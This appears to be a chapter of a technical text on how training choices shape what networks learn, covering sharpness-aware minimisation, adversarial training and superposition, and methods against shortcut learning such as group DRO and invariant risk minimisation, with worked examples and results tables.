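Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. If the loss near a solution is $50w^2$, moving $w$ by 0.1 raises it by 0.5. If it is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, the same move raises it by only 0.005, so SAM prefers the second basin. Each training step first moves uphill by a distance $\rho$, measures the gradient there, then returns and applies that gradient to the original weights:

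$$\tilde{w} = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde{w}).$$

SAM requires two gradient calculations per step. It often improves accuracy, but researchers dispute whether flatness is the reason. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, propose that SAM slows further learning of features that the network has already learned well and gives harder features more chance to develop. They trained image classifiers on data with two features that both helped predict the answer, then trained probes to read each feature from the activations. The table gives the probes' error rates for the harder feature.

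| Dataset | Harder feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Person's gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Object in a photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Item of clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

The improvement is clear for CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, but the other two differences are about as large as the variation between runs or smaller. Better features are not always desirable. On CelebA, SAM made a person's gender easier to read from the activations, and on Waterbirds the harder feature was the background, which a bird classifier should ignore. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

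Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that SAM usually reduced the number of directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations, which complicates the view that it produces richer features. In the last layer of one image transformer, the number fell from 680 to 617. In a simple network, SAM did this partly by switching some neurons off. But when the researchers imposed a low rank directly, generalisation did not improve, so the lower rank doesn't explain SAM's benefit. For pruned networks, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report that existing versions of SAM brought limited gains on corrupted images, and that adjusting $\rho$ to the number of weights removed worked better.

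A large learning rate is a simpler way to change what a network learns. It produced more monosemantic neurons in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested image classifiers on data with misleading clues. In one dataset, each image contained two digits. The dimmer left digit determined the answer, but the brighter right digit matched it in 97.5 per cent of training images. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied more on the left digit and kept more of their accuracy after the researchers removed neurons.

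Barsbey and colleagues link the effect to confident mistakes on the few images where the clues disagree. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, its loss on that image is 4.6, compared with 0.9 for a probability of 0.4. A network that relies too strongly on the misleading digit therefore has a high loss on these images. Large learning rates compared well with other settings across several datasets, architectures and optimisers, so the evidence for them is some of the broadest for any setting in this area. But a rate that is too large can prevent learning altogether, as the modular addition sweep showed.

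### How precisely these settings select a circuit

No optimiser or setting has reliably favoured readable, robust or fair circuits across tasks. The evidence on readability is mostly indirect. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports much sparser activations in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon, but sparse activations don't guarantee monosemantic neurons. For robustness, the ranking depends on the test. Muon did well on blurred images but badly on an unseen counting step. None of these comparisons measured whether a network treats groups fairly.

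Lampinen and colleagues found that the optimiser, architecture and task interact in ways that can shift or even reverse a network's tendency to represent easy features more strongly. Developers also can't always use the optimiser that tends to produce the circuits they want. Networks trained with SGD generalised best on the counting task, but SGD trains large language models poorly.

Sager and colleagues came closest to precise control, because they changed one part of the update rule and could predict the result. Their method also spread the computation in networks trained on several other tasks, including a transformer with a wide MLP, but had little effect where the circuit was already spread out. The method controls how many neurons implement an algorithm, but a developer who wants a network to learn Nested instead of Equal-Count has to control which algorithm it learns.

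## Adversarial training and robust features

Adversarial training perturbs a network's inputs during training, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs its weights. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, even though a person would still give the original answer. The change can be too small to see. A network that makes such a mistake must be sensitive to something people ignore, so training it to resist these changes may also alter the features it learns.

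### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training minimises the loss under the most damaging small change to each input:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\, w),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is its largest permitted size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as two parts of this one problem. An attacker solves the inner maximisation, and a developer solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the algorithm changes each input in the direction that raises the loss, usually over several small steps, and keeps the total change within the limit. It then updates the weights on the altered inputs, with the original answers as labels. If the search takes seven steps, each update needs eight gradient calculations instead of one.

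The developer also has to choose how to measure the size of a change. Two common measures are the largest change to any single number in the input and the Euclidean length of the whole change. A 32 × 32 pixel colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each number by only about 0.009.

### Many weak features and one strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a simple linear example to show why tiny changes can do so much damage. The answer $y$ is either +1 or −1, and a classifier can use two kinds of evidence:

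- One strong feature equals $y$ in 95 per cent of cases and $-y$ in the rest.
- Each of 10,000 weak features equals $0.04y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the answer only 51.6 per cent of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, a quarter of the signal, so the sign of the average matches it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

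Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.08. Moving each weak feature by that amount in the wrong direction shifts their average from about $0.04y$ to about $-0.04y$, so the classifier is almost always wrong. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.92 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95 per cent of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training produces the first solution and adversarial training the second. They also proved that no classifier can have the advantages of both. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of $e$ has an accuracy of at most $19e$ under attack, so one with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy falls to 19 per cent or less. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the task itself.

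### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets contain the same two kinds of evidence. They use "feature" for any number $f(x)$ that one could calculate from an input, whether or not a network represents it. With answers of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0,$$

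and it is robust if it remains useful under the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

In the linear example, the strong feature scores 0.90 before the attack and 0.82 after it. Each weak feature goes from 0.04 to −0.04, which makes it useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds because both help predict the answer.

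Ilyas and colleagues tested this account by building two kinds of dataset from CIFAR-10. For the first, they recorded an adversarially trained network's last-layer activations for each training image. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the label of the image it imitated. The new image should therefore contain the features that the robust network uses, while any other features should be unrelated to the label. They trained a new network on these images with ordinary training. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source. The last column of the table gives accuracy under changes of length up to 0.25.

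| Training images | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The second experiment used images that seem mislabelled. The researchers might change a photograph of a dog imperceptibly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". When the false labels were random, a new network trained only on such images was right on 63.3 per cent of the original, correctly labelled test images. Guessing would score 10 per cent. In a harder version, every class received the label of the next class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent. It must have relied on the imperceptible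 changes more than on the visible content, so those changes contained real information about the classes.

A control experiment supports this reading. When the researchers used a robust network to create the changes in the harder version, the new network scored only 5.8 per cent on the true labels but 65.5 per cent on the shifted ones, because it had learned to match what was visible in an image to the shifted label, for example by calling a dog a cat.

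These experiments suggest that adversarial training changes a network's internal representations as well as its answers. The rebuilt images preserved what each source network represented in its last layer, and only those rebuilt from the robust network gave a new network much resistance to attack. The effect also appeared in new networks with different architectures, so it did not depend on copying the source's weights. However, nobody traced the circuits that computed these features, and the rebuilt images passed on only part of the robustness (48.2 per cent against 82.5 per cent).

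Researchers disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them. Some adversarial examples may not involve non-robust features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes.

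### Readable gradients and lower accuracy

If a robust network ignores details people cannot see, its workings might be easier for people to recognise. Tsipras and colleagues looked at the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change to that pixel would affect the loss. The gradients looked like noise in ordinary networks, but in adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

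They also let the search make much larger changes than those used in training. Images changed to mislead an ordinary network looked like the originals with noise added, while those changed to mislead a robust network often looked like real members of another class. The changes that altered the robust network's classification were closer to those that would alter a person's.

The evidence for readability consists of example pictures, without ratings from people, and Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments exploratory. A clear gradient shows only which pixels matter, not how the network combines them. Still, the result helps explain why interpretability may have to begin in training. Ilyas and colleagues note that if a network relies on patterns people cannot perceive, an explanation that shows only recognisable shapes must leave out part of what the network uses. Adversarial training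 changes the network so that a readable explanation can also be more accurate.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy from 95.3 to 90.8 per cent, nearly doubling the error rate. Tsipras and colleagues found that the drop grew with the size of the changes made to the training images. With very little training data, however, adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered images acted as extra examples. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that isn't robust.

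An average can also hide poor performance for particular groups or classes. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites research in which adversarially trained models had uneven accuracy and robustness across classes.

### Attacks that exploit shared neurons

The robust-features account locates the weakness in the data. A rival account locates it in superposition, the way a network packs its features into too few neurons. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), a later layer that reads feature $j$ receives

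$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose feature $j$ has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and the attacker can raise every feature by 0.05. Raising feature $j$ itself adds 0.05 to its reading, while raising the other 100 adds $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

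This account would explain why robust networks look more interpretable, since a network with less superposition could be both easier to read and harder to attack. It also implies that such a network could store fewer features. If the vulnerability comes from the data, a developer should remove or discourage non-robust features, whereas if it comes from superposition, giving features separate directions should help even when the network keeps all of them.

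In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They first made the features rarer, which encourages superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, apart from a dip when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the models adversarially, and superposition fell. The average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

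Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave stronger evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. They trained small networks with a narrow layer to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. Because they knew the correct class for every possible input, they could exclude changes to the input that altered it. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a separate direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. As they added classes without widening the layer, accuracy under attack fell steadily. The successful attacks closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps between directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match).

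Both accounts can explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning the same non-robust features, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to networks arranging their features in similar ways. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time when the data did not determine how features were arranged and 98 per cent when correlations in the data fixed the arrangement.

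Stevinson and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in image transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When the layer before the output had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the wider network, so it must have had other weaknesses. They conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but not necessary for it. The linear example fits this conclusion, because its classifier is easy to attack even though it doesn't compress its features.

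### Why adversarial training might reduce superposition

Adversarial training might reduce superposition only as a by-product of making a network robust. If the network becomes robust by dropping fragile features, fewer features are left to share the same neurons. The reduction in superposition therefore does not show that superposition caused the original weakness.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested this explanation in a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, the ordinary model kept all 100 features. This connects the two accounts, since adversarial training removes non-robust features and superposition falls as a result.

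However, the test made that outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so missing a strong feature would add about 900 times as much squared error as missing a weak one. Almost any pressure to drop features would therefore remove the weak ones first. Elimadi also chose levels of sparsity at which adversarial training was already known to make the model drop more features.

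Larger networks don't always drop features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features an image network was using. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the autoencoder's total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of them accounts for 97 per cent of the activation and the other three for 1 per cent each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

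Adversarial training increased the number of effective features to as much as twice its original value when networks had to distinguish only two classes, but reduced it by up to 60 per cent when they had to distinguish ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, whereas one without it has to drop some.

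These results seem to conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis, who also tested ResNet-18 image classifiers. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. But their classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a harder task to push a network towards fewer features. The studies also used different measures of superposition, both of which depend on how well the autoencoder works.

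The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes mainly from toy models. In realistic networks, adversarial training changes the features, but not always in the same direction. Gorton and Lewis could not adjust superposition directly in a realistic network. Bereska and colleagues suggest doing so with an architectural change such as SoLU and then measuring robustness. If a network with less superposition but the same data and accuracy resisted attacks better, that would be much stronger evidence that superposition causes vulnerability.

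### Smaller circuits in an adversarially trained language model

Adversarial training is harder to apply to text because words can't be changed by small amounts. One solution is to perturb the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) used this method to continue training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens. A control model started from the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order, without the perturbations.

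The control model and the most robust model both completed sentences such as "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the right name more than 99 per cent of the time, which allowed a comparison of how they did the same task. An attack raised the control model's loss by 1.64 and the most robust model's by only 0.36.

The robust model's activations were somewhat simpler. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed them with 2.7 per cent less error, and 1,196 of its features were active on the task, compared with 1,612 for the control. Elimadi then searched for circuits among the model's 32,491 connections between attention heads and MLPs. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains when the circuit's connections carry values from the original sentence and all other connections carry values from a version with the names swapped.

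| Faithfulness required | Connections, control model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The figures are approximate because the search tried only certain circuit sizes. But the robust model's advantage at 90 and 95 per cent also appeared in the other models that passed the robustness checks, and in a pair trained on a different collection of text. A rough account of the behaviour was no easier to extract from the robust model, but a nearly complete one needed far fewer connections than in the control model, perhaps because the control model spread the last part of the computation over many minor components.

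Adversarial training therefore changed this model's internal mechanism, or at least how widely it was spread through the model, while the model's answers on the task stayed almost the same. The experiment did not establish whether the two models used different algorithms. Adversarial training also lowered the score on a second task, choosing a year later than one in the prompt, from 0.67 to 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study covers one small model and doesn't test behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, so it cannot show whether adversarial training would change the mechanisms behind such behaviours in a large chatbot.

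### Robustness to other kinds of change

Adversarial training prepares a network for a particular set of changes, and its robustness may not extend beyond them. In the linear example, the adversarially trained classifier relies on a single strong feature, which makes it safe when every feature can move by 0.08. But if an attacker can instead move just one feature by 2, they can flip the strong feature and defeat this classifier every time. The same attack hardly affects the ordinary classifier, because moving one weak feature by 2 shifts the average of all 10,000 by only 0.0002.

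Similarly, rotating an image slightly leaves the object easy to recognise but can change many pixels by large amounts, which puts the rotated image outside the limit used in training. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of changes depends on the application.

The evidence is better that robustness to one method of searching for damaging changes carries over to other methods within the same limit. Ilyas and colleagues tried longer searches and a different attack objective on a network trained with the rebuilt images, and its accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. Such checks matter because a network can appear robust when the search is too weak to find the damaging changes. Elimadi similarly required the robust language models to hold up almost as well against a ten-step search as against a single step. Both of these searches changed the numbers that represent tokens,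 so it is unknown whether the models would also be more robust to misspelled or reworded text.

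## Training against reliance on shortcuts

Adversarial training discourages features that a tiny change to the input can flip, but a network can also fail by relying on large, obvious ones. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data through a correlation that does not hold elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells cows from camels by the landscape, because most of its training pictures showed cows in green fields and camels in deserts. The network fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

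### A rule that is right 95 per cent of the time

To study the problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. A network has to say whether each bird is a landbird or a waterbird. In most of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird:

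| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that looked only at the background would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images, or 95 per cent. It would be wrong on every one of the other 240. Worst-group accuracy exposes this failure by taking the lowest accuracy of any group:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{accuracy}_g.$$

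The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0 per cent. A network that ignored the background and recognised 90 per cent of the birds in each group would have a lower average accuracy than the background rule, but a worst-group accuracy of 90 per cent.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way, and it averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy on test images but only 60.0 per cent on its worst group. Yet it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it must have fitted those 56 in a way that didn't carry over to new images.

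### Why training favours the easier feature

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested how strong this bias is, using artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks to chance accuracy, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. Increasing the number of complex features did not reduce the networks' reliance on the simple one.

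*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation based on the usual classification loss. In a task with two classes, let $m$ be the network's output, counted as positive if it favours the right answer. The loss on an example and the size of its gradient are

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

The gradient is 0.5 at $m = 0$ but only 0.0067 at $m = 5$. Once the background alone has raised the output for an image to 5, that image contributes about 75 times less to learning anything else, such as the bird's shape. The images with mismatched backgrounds still have large gradients, but they are few, and a large network can memorise them.

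The shortcut can be the harder feature to learn, and Springer and colleagues treated the background in Waterbirds this way. Simplicity bias can also be useful, since ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the easy feature also holds in new data. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this bias can widen the performance gap between groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for a network than another's.

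### Spectral decoupling

The remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation* is to replace weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

$$L = \sum_i \log(1 + e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i m_i^2.$$

Without a penalty, a larger $m$ always lowers the loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on an example is lowest at about $m = 1.6$, and becoming more confident than that raises it. This limits the network's response to the strongest feature and lets its response to other features grow. The researchers call the method spectral decoupling. They proved that the penalty separates the learning of different features, but only for a simplified model of very wide networks with two classes.

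They tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, a dataset devised by Arjovsky and colleagues. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly would score 75 per cent. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80 per cent of images in one training set and 90 per cent in another, but in only 10 per cent of test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7 per cent on the test set, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4 per cent. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0 per cent.

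The researchers then removed the digits and left only the colours. Both networks trained on coloured images scored 9.4 per cent, so both had learned the colour rule. But the network trained with the penalty was much less confident when it used colour, and a digit's shape could outweigh its colour. Spectral decoupling had kept the shortcut but made the network use shape as well.

The method also worked on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network has to identify hair colour and very few of the blond people are men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. Developers don't need to identify the shortcut, but they do have to choose the strength of the penalty. For Colored MNIST the researchers chose it using the test environment, which a developer could not normally do, and for CelebA they used a variant with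 four settings to tune.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

If a developer knows the shortcut, they can train against it directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_w \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\big[\ell(f(x; w), y)\big].$$

In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land can then matter more than the 3,498 landbirds on land. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$ that changes gradually:

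$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q \ell_{g'}}},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss. With $\eta_q = 0.1$, a group whose loss is 2 higher than another's gains about 22 per cent in relative weight at each step. Training takes less than 5 per cent longer than usual. The main requirement is information, since every training image needs a label for its group. The network doesn't need these labels once it is in use.

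The new objective often fails by itself because a large network can fit every training image, which leaves no group with a high training loss to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds, so that the network could no longer fit every image. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Training method | Standard penalty, training images | Standard penalty, test images | Strong penalty, training images | Strong penalty, test images |
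|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 60.0% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | 100% | 76.9% | 97.5% | 84.6% |

With the strong penalty, ordinary training kept average accuracy high but lost accuracy on the rare groups, while group DRO maintained accuracy on the rare groups. Stopping training early had a similar effect. Both group DRO and the penalty were needed, because the penalty alone increased reliance on the shortcut, and on CelebA group DRO with standard settings did no better than ordinary training.

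Accuracy also drops more between training and test images for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the largest group. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent.

With settings chosen from a wider search, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7 to 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds and from 47.8 to 88.9 per cent on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Showing the network equal numbers of examples from each group worked almost as well on the two image datasets, but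 slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI.

### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Often nobody has labelled the shortcut, but the data come from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries. Arjovsky and colleagues call these sources environments, and their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), uses the differences between them. If 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another, the link between cows and grass is unstable, but the link between cows and their shape should hold in both.

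IRM looks for internal features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $v$ is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, v} \sum_e R^e(v \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in \arg\min_{\bar{v}} R^e(\bar{v} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. In Colored MNIST, this rules out colour as a basis for prediction. If colour were the only evidence, the best output for a red image would be the log odds of the label, which are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the first training environment and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the second, so no single output is best in both. The digit predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time in both environments, so the best output based on the digit alone is $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ in both.

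Solving the problem exactly would mean training a new classifier for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{s}\, R^e(s\,\Phi)\big|_{s=1} \right\rVert^2 \right).$$

The number $s$ multiplies all the outputs, which $\Phi$ now produces directly. The penalty is positive if scaling the outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment.

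On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 66.9 per cent accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1 per cent for ordinary training. Group DRO is less suited to this case if the groups are just the two training environments. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both, so a network can lower even the worse environment's loss by using colour.

IRM doesn't require the developer to name the shortcut, but the shortcut's strength has to vary between the training environments. Developers usually mix all the data together, which destroys the information about this variation. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that rules stable across the training environments stay stable in new ones, but the number of environments required grows with the size of the model. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, though two environments were enough on Colored MNIST.

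### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for making networks work in unfamiliar domains, such as sketches after training on photographs, but they had tested them with different networks and tuned them in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under the same conditions. The nine included IRM, which both had worked on. Their benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time from training, tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

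With settings chosen using held-out images from the training domains, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table includes CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's activations match across domains. The last two columns average over the three Colored MNIST environments, each held out of training in turn.

| Method | All seven datasets, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on the hidden domain |
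|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST appeared only when the researchers chose its settings using the hidden domain. A developer who instead picks the settings with the best accuracy on the training environments will pick those that use colour. In the original experiment, the ordinary network scored 87.4 per cent on those environments and the IRM network scored 70.8 per cent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

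DomainBed is a weaker test of methods aimed at a known shortcut. In most of its datasets, a new domain changes how objects look but not which label is right, and group DRO used whole domains as its groups. Group DRO's poor result on DomainBed therefore does not contradict its success on Waterbirds, where the groups identified exactly the images on which the shortcut fails.

Newer comparisons still give little support to methods that seek invariant features, but some other methods now clearly beat ordinary training. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. On five DomainBed datasets, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 65.5 per cent and CORAL, which seeks invariant features, averaged 65.0 per cent. CLIPood, which keeps the network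 close to its pretrained state, reached 78.1 per cent. But CLIP scored 71.5 per cent without fine-tuning. Much of CLIPood's advantage therefore came from preserving features that ordinary fine-tuning damaged. On images that CLIP matched poorly with their labels before fine-tuning, CLIPood scored only 57.1 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for a network trained on the target domain.

*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) also reports that averaging the weights or answers of several networks beats ordinary training, though this requires training every network. In a table in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM scored 52.2 per cent on four datasets and ordinary training scored 59.8 per cent. An optimiser that seeks flat basins scored 61.9 per cent, but ordinary training matched this with a newer image transformer.

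*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these recent comparisons, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video and sound. It describes the gains from specialised methods as marginal, which is fair for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6 per cent and ordinary training 65.6 per cent. The gain was larger for diagnosing faults in motors, where the best method scored 78.2 per cent and ordinary training 69.9 per cent. No method was consistently best, and one that did very well at recognising actions came last at diagnosing motor faults.

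The result can also depend on which parts of the network are trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduced a method for finding stable features that beat the alternatives by 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets when the pretrained layers were frozen. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on one split, the new method scored 95.0 per cent, IRM 95.2 and ordinary training 95.1. That split tested the models on photographs, which the pretrained network already handled well, so no method had much room to improve.

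### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods assume that the network needs to learn differently. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that an ordinary network had often learned the right feature already. They trained networks on Waterbirds and then tested them on birds against a plain grey background:

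| Training images with matching backgrounds | Worst group, original test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained only on matching backgrounds could recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its output for an image was roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if positive numbers mean "waterbird", a waterbird might contribute +2 and a land background −3, which gives −1, the wrong answer. On a grey background, only the +2 remains and the answer is right.

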